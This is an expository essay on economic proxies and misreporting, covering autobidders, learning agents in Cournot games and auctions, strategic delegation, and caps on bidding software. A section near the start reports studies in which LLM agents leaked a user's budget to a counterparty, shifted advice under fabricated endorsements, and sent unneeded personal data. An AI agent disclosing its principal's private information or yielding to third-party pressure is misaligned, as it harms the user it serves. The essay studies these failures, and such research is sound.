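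A human agent who did this would have violated the duty of loyalty. But the law disciplines human agents by making them pay for misconduct, which a program cannot do. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train models to be loyal. The usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't cover loyalty, because they don't specify whose interests come first when a third party is involved.

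### Whom do language models serve?

The third party may be the person on the other side of the deal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On? (2026)* argues that researchers have trained and tested language models almost entirely on conversations with the user they serve. When a model phones a restaurant or bargains with a supplier for its user, it talks to someone else, who may flatter or pressure it into giving away information. A model that tends to be helpful in general might then help that person instead of its user.

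*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of this kind. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. In financial-advice scenarios, it changed its recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency. The researchers also scored how much exploitable information another model could recover from a single reply, giving more weight to more damaging facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 37%. Further training cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in models of that size and raised their usefulness to the principal by up to 11 points. That training could have changed both what the models aimed for and how well they achieved it, so the improvement doesn't show which caused the earlier failures.

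A booking or shopping platform can also steer the model. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models by having them make bookings on a simulated platform. In a typical task, the correct choice was the cheapest option that met the user's requirement, and a decoy cost 10% to 25% more but had the highest rating. To succeed, a model also had to protect the user's personal details, ask for permission when necessary and report its actions truthfully. Success rates ranged from 2% to 82%.

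Liu ran each booking in a plain version and in versions that each changed one feature. This design can test for divided loyalty, much as the second-price auction does. A model that gave weight to the platform's interests should have been more likely to choose the decoy when it was labeled "sponsored", but the label shifted choices only slightly. Forms that asked for two unnecessary "recommended" details did much more harm. With those forms, the share of bookings in which a model sent a detail the service didn't need rose from 2.4% to 58%.

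The pattern looks more like limited skill than divided loyalty. The models had no stake in the platform's revenue. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, success rose from 10% for the smallest model to 82% for the largest. A simple rule-based program succeeded every time, so the tasks were possible.

Models may even serve buyers better than a platform's own software. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust? (2026)* compares the sellers that language models chose on Amazon with those chosen by BuyBox, the algorithm that picks Amazon's default seller. The models put more weight on price and ratings, even without guidance on what to prioritize, while BuyBox heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped. This difference is what we would expect if BuyBox served Amazon's interests, but it does not prove disloyalty, because some buyers may prefer Amazon's delivery.

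None of this shows how an assistant would behave if its own provider earned a commission from the $450 seller. In Liu's experiment and in *Loyal Agents*, the pressure came from outside parties, and the models' developers gained nothing when a model gave in. One could test this with Riedl and Desai's example by keeping the offers the same, changing only which seller pays the provider, and checking whether the assistant's choice changes.

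### When a limited proxy needs a different goal

A proxy with limited skill can serve its principal better if it pursues a goal other than the principal's own. Suppose an advertiser has $50, enough for one ad slot. Monday's slot is worth $60 to the advertiser and Tuesday's is worth $120, and each costs $50. Its autobidder plans only one day ahead and buys any slot worth more than its price. If the advertiser reports both values honestly, the autobidder buys Monday's slot for a profit of $10. If the advertiser reports that Monday's slot is worthless, the autobidder buys Tuesday's slot for a profit of $70. W, the gain from misreporting, is therefore $60, although nobody's interests conflict. The advertiser would not need to misreport if the autobidder could plan two days ahead.

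The computer scientists and psychologists Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed a general version of this idea in 2009 and 2010. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers usually set the reward equal to whatever they want to achieve. The optimal reward problem asks which reward would lead a particular learner to do best by the designer's own measure:

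best reward = the R that maximizes F(behaviour of the learner when its reward is R),

where F is the designer's measure of success. The designer's reward function plays the part of the report, and the learner's behaviour is the action. The gap between F under the best reward and F when the designer uses F itself as the reward is the learner's W. With enough knowledge and computing power, the learner would do as well as possible with F itself. A limited learner may need something else.

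In one of the group's simulations, an artificial creature's success was measured by how much time it spent not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward the researchers found also depended on thirst, although thirst did not count towards success. A learner rewarded only for eating has to discover that drinking now makes a meal possible many steps later. A reward that reflects thirst lets it learn the value of drinking straight away.

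A misleading goal can become harmful once the learner improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) addresses this by looking for rewards that speed up learning and are invariant, meaning that they don't change which behaviour is best. In one test, a learner has to cross a room, a 7-by-7 grid, to reach a goal in the corner. The original reward is concentrated at the goal, so a learner elsewhere in the room gets little guidance. A teacher who already knows the best routes adds rewards at a few other points. Because the added rewards are invariant, a learner skilled enough not to need them would still take a best route. The false report of 133.33 is not invariant, so it starts to cost the advertiser money once the designer corrects the autobidder.

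Devidze also describes a version in which the teacher adjusts the rewards as the learner improves, and another in which the learner designs its own rewards without a teacher. When there is a teacher, the method assumes that the teacher already knows how to do the task. That suits training, but people often hire a proxy because they lack that knowledge.

The training reward in *Loyal Agents* is a recent example of a designed goal. For tasks that involve private information, it equals the usefulness of the model's reply minus half its leakage score. A tenant minds her landlord learning her budget only because the landlord may then ask for more rent. The penalty includes that later harm in the score for a single reply, so the model can learn to avoid it without predicting the rest of the conversation.

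Users can also change a model's goal when they write its instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. The deal lost value with each round of delay, and the instructions specified how patient each side was. A firm can give its model a figure that differs from its true cost of delay. Stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain in how the two sides split the gains. The best level of patience to state depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

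If every model bargained perfectly, the best setting would not depend on the model, so limited skill probably explains part of this result. But both sides knew the stated patience, and a negotiator may concede more to an opponent that appears willing to wait. Misstating patience could therefore benefit the principal even with a perfectly skilled proxy.

Other results from the experiment show limited skill more clearly. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. But not every difference followed skill. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. All the models had the same kind of instructions, and nothing in the experiment rewarded the Qwen models for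 favouring either side, though a seller using Qwen might still suspect that its model secretly favoured buyers.

### What the instructions leave out

A proxy can be loyal and skilled and still do badly because its principal has not told it enough. Suppose an advertiser with value 100 and another with value 300 use the same autobidder in a first-price auction, and the only instruction it accepts is "get me customers at a reasonable price". The instruction doesn't reveal the advertiser's value, and the two values are equally likely, so the autobidder bids 100 for both, the best bid on average. The first advertiser should have bid 50 and the second 150, and each loses 8.33 by bidding 100 instead.

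Neither advertiser can recover any of this loss by misreporting, because the software accepts only one instruction. W is therefore zero, and the whole 8.33 is out-of-reach loss. If the autobidder also accepted "be cautious" and "be aggressive" and bid 50 and 150 in response, both advertisers could get their best bids without lying. A better report can therefore be truthful. When instructions are in ordinary language, W can be positive because the principal left something out or worded it badly.

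One remedy is for the proxy to fill the gaps sensibly. As Riedl and Desai explain, the law gives human agents implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100, with delivery by 10 a.m., may choose the courier. Choosing a $95 service over a $75 one with a recent record of problems would probably be reasonable. An agent who spent $150 without authority would have to pay the extra $50.

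A single sentence in the user's instructions can change what counts as reasonable. Liu also asked models to cancel subscriptions on platforms that tried to keep the customer by offering a discount or a pause. When the user had said in advance not to accept such offers, no model accepted one. Without that instruction, four models did. Some users who ask to cancel would welcome a discount, so a model that accepts one may be guessing wrongly about its user without being disloyal or incompetent.

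Another remedy is for the proxy to ask the user questions. In Liu's booking tasks, a program that asked the user before every step always succeeded, but it asked an average of 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. The more successful language models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so choosing which questions to ask appears to be part of a proxy's skill.

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested how much good questions can reduce the number of exchanges a proxy needs with a bidder. In the auctions studied, people bid on bundles of items. Six items can form 64 bundles, counting the empty one, and few people would want to put a value on each. A conventional proxy asks about particular bundles and prices until it has learned enough. The language-model proxies in the study also estimated the values of bundles they had not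 asked about. The study measured efficiency, the total value of the final allocation as a share of the highest possible total. To reach 75% efficiency, the conventional proxy needed about ten exchanges with each bidder, while a language-model proxy needed four, or two if it began with an open-ended question about the bidder's preferences.

The same language model, GPT-4o mini, played both the 27 simulated bidders in the experiment and their proxies. A model may interpret its own descriptions more easily than people's, so the savings could be smaller with real bidders.

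Huang and colleagues also assume that bidders are honest with their proxies. They note that research on such auctions has traditionally set misreporting aside, and they suggest that free-form language may discourage it because even defining a profitable lie is hard. But bidders have a reason to try, because winners pay the value their proxy reported for the bundle. A proxy that learned a bidder's values perfectly would therefore leave the bidder with no profit, as a value-faithful autobidder does in a first-price auction.

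By design, the proxies multiply each value they estimate by 0.75, partly to keep bidders from overpaying. If a proxy correctly estimates that a bundle is worth $100, it reports $75, which leaves the bidder a $25 profit if it wins at that price. The proxies don't discount values that the bidder states directly, so a bidder may do better to leave a value for the proxy to estimate than to state it honestly. Better questions can make instructions more complete without making honesty the bidder's best strategy.

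People also differ in how well they write instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, asked participants to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer and another for a seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal would create $4,000 for them to divide. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents won more of this money, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting.

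Everyone therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste should not have affected the results. Yet outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same deal themselves. The wording of the instructions accounted for 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%. The agents had no information about the writers, so these characteristics could affect the results only through the instructions. Better models made little difference.

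Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an AI agent well "machine fluency". In terms of W, less fluent participants missed out on money their agents could have obtained. Participants could test their agents as often as they liked, but this did not close the gap. The gains from better instructions cannot be summed across participants, because once two agents agree on a price, an extra $500 for one side is $500 less for the other. What a participant can gain from rewriting the instructions therefore depends on the other side's instructions.

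## When the other players' agents react

A principal can have a reason to lie even to a loyal, skilled proxy. In the earlier examples, a false report helped the principal because it corrected the proxy's action while the other players' behaviour stayed fixed. If the other players use software that adapts, a false report can also change what that software does. The principal may gain more from that change than it loses from its own proxy's worse choices.

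### Direct and reaction effects

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show this with Cournot's 1838 model of competition, in which two firms sell the same good and each decides how much to produce. In their example, the price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's unit cost is 1/2. Each firm tells its software its unit cost, and the software sets output over many rounds.

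The software uses the reported cost to minimize its regret over these rounds. In this game, the average outputs of two such programs settle at the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs. If both firms report their true costs, each produces 1/6, the price is 2/3 and each earns 1/36. Each program's output is then the best response to the other's, so the within-range regret W is zero for both firms.

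Suppose the first firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead. Its software then calculates a larger margin on each unit and produces more, which lowers the price. The rival's software responds by producing less, so the first firm's software produces slightly more again. If the two programs took turns choosing best responses, the first firm's output would rise from 0.167 to 0.229, the rival's would fall to 0.135, the first firm's would rise to 0.245, and so on, converging to 1/4 for the first firm and 1/8 for the rival. The first firm's true cost is 1/2, so it then earns 1/4 × (5/8 − 1/2) = 1/32.

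The gain has two parts. The direct effect is the change in the principal's payoff when its proxy's action changes and the others' behaviour stays fixed. The reaction effect is the further change when the others respond:

total gain = (payoff from the new action, others fixed − honest payoff) + (payoff from the new action after others react − payoff from the new action, others fixed).

| Case | First firm's output | Rival's output | Price | First firm's profit |
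|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 (0.0278) |
| First firm reports 3/8, rival's output fixed | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 | 1/48 (0.0208) |
| First firm reports 3/8, rival's software reacts | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 (0.0313) |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 (0.0200) |

The direct effect is 1/48 − 1/36 = −1/144, and the reaction effect is 1/32 − 1/48 = +1/96. Together they raise the firm's profit by 1/288, which is one eighth of the original 1/36.

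When an honest report already leads the proxy to its best response, the direct effect cannot be positive, so any gain must come from the other agents' reaction. The split between the two effects depends on what is held fixed. The table uses the first firm's final output of 1/4. If the firm's software instead adapted to a rival that stayed at 1/6, it would produce 11/48 and the firm would earn 55/2304. The direct effect would then be −1/256 and the reaction effect 17/2304, but the total would be the same.

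A report of 3/8 is best because it leads the software to choose the output of a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to its output before its rival chooses. The software would produce less with an honest report because it treats the rival's output as given.

The rival can misreport too. When each firm's report is the best response to the other's, both report 2/5, and each earns only 1/50, or 0.02. A firm that went back to honesty while its rival still reported 2/5 would earn even less, 4/225, or about 0.0178. Kolumbus and Nisan use the term "meta-game" for this game between the users, in which reports are the moves.

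A firm with a large enough cost advantage can keep its gain from misreporting. Suppose its unit cost is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.65. With honest reports, both produce and the first firm earns 0.080. If it reports 0.3 instead, its software produces enough to lower the price to 0.65, the rival's software stops producing, and the first firm earns 0.0875. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in two-firm games of this kind, honest reporting by both firms is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway or both have zero costs.

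### A gain without any change in the proxy's average play

The reaction effect can account for the whole gain. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. The first player wins 2 if both choose heads, wins 1 if both choose tails, and loses 1 if they differ. The second player loses 1 if they match, wins 3 if it alone chooses heads, and wins 1 if it alone chooses tails.

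With honest reports, the first player's software chooses heads two thirds of the time, the second player's software chooses heads two fifths of the time, and the first player averages 1/5. Suppose the first player instead tells its software that a match on heads is worth only 1. Its software still chooses heads two thirds of the time, but the second player's software now chooses heads half the time, which raises the first player's average to 1/3. The direct effect is zero and the reaction effect is 2/15.

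In equilibrium, each program's average play leaves the other with nothing to gain from favouring heads or tails. If the first player's software assigns less value to matching heads, the second player's must choose heads more often to maintain that balance. The second player's software never receives the false report, but it adapts to the first program's moves, and the average play of both programs approaches the equilibrium for the reported payoffs.

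The second user can also gain by misreporting. But when both users choose their best reports, each gets exactly what they would have gotten if both had been honest. In the output game above, by contrast, strategic reporting costs both users money.

### Why learning agents reverse the auction results

In Kolumbus and Nisan's work on auctions, two learning agents repeatedly bid against each other for the same kind of item. The main example uses the multiplicative weights algorithm. An agent gives a weight to every bid it could make, up to the value its user reported. After each round, it works out what each bid would have earned and raises the weights of the successful ones. It then chooses its next bid at random, favouring bids with larger weights.

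In a second-price auction between a bidder with value 0.4 and a rival with value 0.5, the bidder almost always loses if both report their values honestly. If the bidder reports a value of 1 instead, its agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins almost every round. The average price is about 0.27, so the bidder earns a profit of about 0.13 per round. In the textbook version of the auction, the rival would bid 0.5, and the bidder would lose 0.1 by winning.

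The price is low because the losing agent stops learning. It can't bid above 0.5, and once the other agent always does, every bid the losing agent could make would lose and earn zero. The algorithm therefore leaves the weights on those bids roughly as they were after the first few rounds, with some probability on every bid from 0 to 0.5. Bids spread evenly over that range would average 0.25. The actual average is slightly higher because the agent won a few early rounds with its higher bids, which increased their weights.

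The losing agent has not failed by the usual standard of regret, because no other bid would have earned its user anything. Its low bids cost its user nothing, but they save the winner a lot of money.

The gain from reporting 1 comes entirely from the rival agent's reaction. With honest reports, the rival's agent wins, and its bids end up spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5. Outbidding it every time would cost 0.45 on average, which is 0.05 more than the item is worth to the first bidder. The direct effect of reporting 1 is therefore −0.05, and the effect of the rival agent's reaction is about +0.18.

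In a first-price auction, the losing agent keeps learning. The winner pays its own bid, so its agent has a reason to try lower bids. But when the winning agent bids much below 0.5, the value reported to the losing agent, the losing agent could have won at a profit, and the weights on its higher bids increase. The losing agent ends up bidding close to 0.5 and the winning agent just above it. A bidder with value 0.4 who reports 1 wins at a price of about 0.5 and loses about 0.1 per round. Since the winner pays roughly what the loser reported, the users face the incentives of a textbook second-price auction, and reporting their true values is their best choice.

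The proof for first-price auctions covers only a single item and two agents whose algorithms rarely choose bids that have done badly so far. It also assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two ad slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other, honest reporting was no longer the best strategy. With two users who both valued the top slot at 1, one did best to report as high a value as possible and the other to report about 0.54. The seller then received 11% of the total value, compared with 31% under honest reports.

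The second-price result depends on how the agents start. Kolumbus and Nisan note that in earlier work, agents learned to bid their full values if they first bid at random for long enough. During that phase, the losing agent sees many rounds that a high bid would have won at a profit. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect the effect to be smaller in practice, where many advertisers with varying values compete.

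### Does the identity G = W cover the reversal?

Dube describes Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal as a special case of the identity G = W, but W excludes the reactions of the other players' agents. In the second-price example, the whole gain comes from those reactions. When both bidders report honestly, the rival's agent bids between 0.4 and 0.5, so no bid would earn the first bidder a profit and W is zero, but the first bidder still gains 0.13 by reporting 1.

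One can rescue the identity by building the others' reactions into the outcome function, which turns actions into payoffs. In Cournot's game, if the first firm keeps producing q, the rival's software ends up producing (1/2 − q)/2. The first firm's long-run profit is therefore

q × (1/2 − q)/2.

This equals 1/36 at the honest output of 1/6 and peaks at 1/32 when q = 1/4. This formula gives W = 1/288, the same as the gain from misreporting.

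The game of heads and tails needs a larger change. The first player's software chooses heads two thirds of the time under both reports, yet the player averages 1/5 under one and 1/3 under the other. No formula based only on the software's average play can produce both numbers, so the outcome function has to take the report as its input. The reports then become the actions, and G = W means only that the best report beats the honest one by the difference between them. In this form the identity covers Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal but doesn't explain it. The reversal comes from what the losing agent learns in each auction format.

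### Regret that takes reactions into account

The regret that these agents minimize, called external regret, takes the others' actual moves as given. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, study an alternative called policy regret, which asks what a fixed action would have earned if the player had used it from the start and the others had responded to it. Let uₜ be the player's payoff in round t, which may depend on all its actions up to then. The two measures are

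external regret = [highest Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) over all actions a] − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = [highest Σ uₜ(a, …, a) over all actions a] − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

In Cournot's game, software that keeps producing 1/6 has no external regret. If it had produced 1/4 throughout, the rival's software would have cut its output, and the firm would have averaged a profit of 1/32 per round instead of 1/36. The software's policy regret is therefore about 1/288 per round, which is also how much its user can gain by making a false report.

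In an example from Arora and colleagues, a player can keep external regret low only by earning very little. The player earns 1/2 for repeating the action it used in both of the last two rounds, 1 for switching to a different action, and nothing if its last two actions differed. Always repeating the same action earns 1/2 per round, and no other plan does better in the long run. But in every round a switch would have earned 1, so a player who always repeats has an external regret of 1/2 per round.

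Arora and colleagues also prove that the two goals are compatible when both players use stable no-regret algorithms, such as multiplicative weights. This is consistent with the gain in Cournot's game because the theorem uses a narrower version of policy regret. That version compares the player's result with what would have happened if it had changed only its most recent actions, over a window that is short relative to the whole game. A stable algorithm barely reacts to so few rounds. But a false report changes the proxy's behaviour from the first round, which gives the rival's software time to adapt fully. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that users should be honest.

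Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues proposed a measure called Repeated Policy Regret in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (June 2026). It compares a player's results with those the player could have got from strategies that respond to the history of play, taking into account that opponents respond too. The paper illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Players who minimize external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, they get 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat has high external regret, because defecting would have scored higher against each cooperative move, but it has no Repeated Policy Regret, because an opponent playing tit-for-tat would have punished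 the defection.

Minimizing this measure is harder, and Liu and colleagues show that it is impossible in general without limits on the players' memory and on how much the comparison strategies can vary over time. Where it is possible, a proxy could give its user the benefit that the user now gets from a false report. Against a rival whose software minimizes only external regret, such a proxy could produce 1/4 in Cournot's game after its user honestly reports 1/2.

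### Strategic delegation and secret instructions

Economists first discovered the reaction effect by studying managers as proxies. In 1985, John Vickers showed that a firm's owner could earn more by hiring a manager who pursued something other than profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd studied owners who choose their managers' pay contracts before the managers compete. This research became known as strategic delegation.

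In the standard version of the model, an owner pays the manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. If the pay puts weight w on profit and 1 − w on revenue, the manager maximizes revenue minus w times cost, as software would if it received a report of w times the true cost. In the example above, a weight of 3/4 on profit has the same effect as reporting a cost of 3/8, and a weight of 4/5 has the same effect as reporting 2/5.

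When firms compete by setting prices, owners distort incentives in the opposite direction. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical goods that cost $100 a unit, and each firm's unit sales equal 436 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both owners report their costs honestly to their proxies, both firms charge $212 and earn $25,088. If the first owner instead reports a cost of $115, its proxy charges $220, the rival's proxy raises its price to $214, and the first firm earns $25,200. The first firm's own price increase lowers its profit by $128 (the direct effect), and the rival's increase raises it by $240 (the reaction effect).

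Both firms gain if both overstate their costs. When each chooses its best report, they report costs of about $115.27 and earn about $26,125. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and more collusive when they choose prices. Whether a principal should overstate or understate its costs therefore depends on how rivals respond, because a rival cuts its output when a firm expands but raises its price when a firm raises its own.

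The evidence that owners design pay this way is mixed at best. Chopin's *Executive compensation in oligopolies* estimated how pay varied with sales and profits and did not confirm the theory's predictions. Most firms rewarded managers for higher profits, but the effects of sales and profits on pay varied widely across firms and industries.

Michael Katz raised a theoretical objection in 1991: the basic models assume that rivals know each manager's contract, but contracts are often secret or easy to renegotiate in private. A rival who cannot see a contract cannot respond to a change in it. An owner with a secret contract therefore does best by making the manager choose the most profitable response to whatever output the owner expects from the rival. If both owners reason this way, the advantage disappears and each firm in the Cournot example earns 1/36 again.

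Learning software weakens this objection. The rival's program has no access to the report of 3/8, but it adapts to the report's effects over repeated rounds. Repetition therefore replaces a public contract, provided the user doesn't change the report. Once the rival has cut its output to 1/8, the first firm's most profitable output is 3/16, which earns 9/256 instead of 8/256. A firm that corrected its report would therefore gain briefly, but its profit would fall back to 1/36 once the rival's software had adapted again. In a single sealed-bid auction, the rival has nothing to observe before it bids, so a secret report cannot influence the rival's bid and Katz's objection holds in full.

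Users can also influence other agents without lying to their own. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user instruct its agent to pay other agents for particular actions. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, both agents normally learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. Suppose the first user's agent offers to pay the other agent slightly more than 1/3 each time the other cooperates. The other agent learns to cooperate, while the first still defects and earns 2 minus the payment, or nearly 5/3. The offer would have cost nothing if the other agent had kept defecting, so its direct effect is zero and the whole gain comes from the other agent's reaction. In second-price auctions, Kolumbus and colleagues find that such payments can leave the seller with almost no revenue.

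### Autobidders with budgets

The budgets and target costs that advertisers report can also affect how rival software bids. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) models advertisers who want as much value as possible within these limits and have no use for leftover money. The advertisers first report their limits, and their autobidders then reach an equilibrium across all the auctions. An auction format is autobidding incentive compatible if no advertiser can get more value by reporting a false limit. Neither first-price nor second-price auctions meet this standard in general.

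Their example has two advertisers and four queries, each sold in a separate second-price auction.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20, and advertiser 2 has a budget of 49. Each autobidder uses uniform bidding, multiplying its advertiser's value for every query by the same number. No other way of bidding does better here under second-price rules.

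If advertiser 1 reports its true budget, the multipliers can settle at 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins queries 1 and 2, together worth 42.1, and pays 19.11. Its autobidder cannot add query 3, because all three would cost 41.86. Advertiser 2 pays 35 for the other two queries and cannot afford to add query 2, which would bring its total to 63.

If advertiser 1 reports a budget of only 10, the multipliers settle at 1 and 0.22. It wins queries 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, and pays 10. (The paper's text once lists query 4 instead of query 3, but its calculations are for query 3.) Advertiser 2 pays 20 for query 4 and cannot add query 3, because the two would cost 50.

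The smaller budget helps because it rules out the earlier outcome. With 10 to spend, advertiser 1 can afford queries 1 and 2 only if advertiser 2's multiplier is at most 0.48. Advertiser 2 could then win query 3 only if advertiser 1's multiplier were below 0.40. But in that case queries 2, 3 and 4 together would cost advertiser 2 less than 36, so its autobidder would raise its bids and win query 2 as well. So the autobidders can settle only where advertiser 1 bids high and advertiser 2 bids low.

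The whole gain comes from the rival's lower bids. If the rival had kept its earlier bids, a budget of 10 would have bought only query 1, worth 2.1. The direct effect is therefore −40 and the reaction effect is +70.

The trick requires precise knowledge of the rival. Alimohammadi and colleagues first give the rival's budget as 40 but use 49 in their calculations. With a rival budget of 40, reporting a budget of 10 could also leave advertiser 1 with only query 1, at multipliers of 0.44 and 0.9. An advertiser that misjudged its rival's budget by 9 could therefore lose almost everything by understating its own.

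Advertisers have less reason to misreport when they want the same queries. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that, with two advertisers, reporting honestly is each advertiser's best strategy in both auction formats if their values rise and fall together closely enough across queries. In the example, by contrast, advertiser 1 values query 2 twice as much as its rival and query 4 only a fifth as much.

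Honesty is also best in first-price auctions if the platform requires uniform bidding. An advertiser then pays its own bid for whatever it wins, so a rival's lower bids can't make those queries cheaper, and there is only one equilibrium for each set of reports. Advertiser 1 gets a value of 55.7 by honestly reporting 20, but only 42.1 by falsely reporting 10, with the same four queries and if the autobidders can divide a query on which they tie. However, uniform bidding is wasteful in a first-price auction, where the cheapest way to win a query is to bid just above the rival. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers could get around the rule by splitting a campaign into several with different limits.

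### When the same reports can lead to several outcomes

In the second-price example, advertiser 1 can also do well by honestly reporting 20. If the multipliers settle at 1 and 0.43, it wins queries 1, 2 and 3 for 20. Its gain from lying therefore depends on which equilibrium the autobidders would have reached if it had been honest.

Alimohammadi and colleagues' standard requires the worst outcome of an honest report to be at least as good as the best outcome of any false one. Liaw and Zhu object that this test cannot rank reports consistently, because a report that can lead to an outcome of either 42.1 or 72.1 would fail even when compared with itself. They propose two weaker tests. An auction is risk-averse incentive compatible if the worst outcome of an honest report is at least as good as the worst outcome of any false one, and optimistic incentive compatible if the same is true of the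 best outcomes.

Second-price auctions provably pass both tests when advertisers report target costs. The proof covers any number of advertisers if autobidders can choose a separate bid for each query, but only two if bidding is uniform. It applies only to reports below the true target, because a higher one could lead the autobidder to overspend.

In an example from Alimohammadi and colleagues, advertiser 1 has a true target cost of 0.6 per unit of value, and its rival has a target of 0.7. Three queries are worth 40, 30 and 20 to advertiser 1, and 10, 13 and 100 to its rival. If advertiser 1 reports its target honestly, it may win only the first query. If it reports 0.4 instead, it can win the first two.

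Under Liaw and Zhu's assumptions and uniform bidding, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Reported target | Possible values won | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0, 40 or 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 0 or 70 | 0 | 70 |

The honest report fails the original test because it may bring 0 or 40 while the false one may bring 70. It passes both new tests because the two reports have the same worst outcome and the same best outcome.

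The worst outcome, zero, occurs when the rival's autobidder bids at least about twice its values on every query. It can do this safely because it pays only advertiser 1's much lower bids. Alimohammadi and colleagues exclude this outcome by implicitly assuming that autobidders bid at least their advertisers' full values, which would make all three queries too expensive for the rival. Liaw and Zhu require only that an autobidder bid at least the target times the value, and their proof for separate bids uses winning bids with no upper limit. Their guarantee for cautious advertisers therefore relies on outcomes that an advertiser may consider very unlikely.

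Liaw and Zhu's results also do not cover budgets. In the four-query example, if no autobidder bids more than its advertiser's full value, advertiser 1 is guaranteed only 42.1 if it honestly reports its budget of 20, but 72.1 if it falsely reports 10. An optimistic advertiser would expect 72.1 either way, but a cautious one that knew its rival's budget was 49 would understate its own.

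## Caps, filters and menus placed on a proxy

Some of Google's bidding software lets advertisers set a maximum bid. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* advises against it, because a limit can stop the software from choosing the bid that best meets the advertiser's target. Restricting a loyal proxy can also give its principal a reason to misreport, even if the other players behave as before.

### A soft cap and a hard cap

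In the first-price auction from the earlier examples, suppose an autobidder bids half the advertiser's reported value against a rival bid spread evenly from 0 to 300. This autobidder is loyal, so an advertiser with value 200 that reports honestly gets the best bid, 100, and an expected payoff of 33.33.

Now suppose the platform passes every bid through a soft cap before it reaches the auction. The cap leaves bids of up to 40 alone and shrinks whatever lies above 40 to two fifths of its size:

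c(b) = b for b up to 40

c(b) = 40 + 0.4 × (b − 40) for b above 40.

If the advertiser honestly reports its value of 200, the autobidder still chooses 100, but the cap reduces the bid to 64 and the expected payoff falls to 136 × 64/300 = 29.01. The advertiser can offset the cap by overstating its value as 380, so that the autobidder chooses 190 and the cap reduces this to 100. The within-range regret W, which was zero without the cap, is now 4.32.

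A hard cap at 40 instead turns every higher bid into a bid of 40. The honest advertiser then earns 160 × 40/300 = 21.33, which is 12.00 less than it earned without a cap. It can't recover any of this by changing its report, because bids above 40 are impossible and lower bids earn less. W is zero, so the advertiser has no reason to lie, although it loses almost three times as much as under the soft cap.

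These two caps differ in severity as well as in kind, so a hard cap at 64 is a fairer comparison with the soft one. An honest report then produces a bid of 64 and a loss of 4.32 under both. The advertiser can recover the whole loss under the soft cap by reporting 380, but it can recover none of it under the hard cap at 64.

### Three properties that no constraint can combine

Dube proves that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the proxy's original reachable range contains a single best action for the principal, a*. A constraint replaces some of the proxy's actions with others from the same range. Dube calls the constraint binding if an honest report produces an action other than a* under the constraint. It is truthful if honest reporting is optimal under the constraint, so that W = 0. It is capability-preserving if some report, honest or not, still produces a*.

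For the advertiser with value 200, the soft cap is binding and capability-preserving but not truthful. The hard cap at 40 is binding and truthful but not capability-preserving. A hard cap at 120 would be truthful and capability-preserving but not binding, because it would leave the honest bid of 100 unchanged.

No constraint has all three properties. Suppose one is both truthful and capability-preserving. Then a* is still reachable, and since it was the best action in the larger original range, it is also the best in the constrained range. Truthfulness means an honest report earns as much as this best action. Only a* earns that much, so the honest report must produce a*, and the constraint does not bind.

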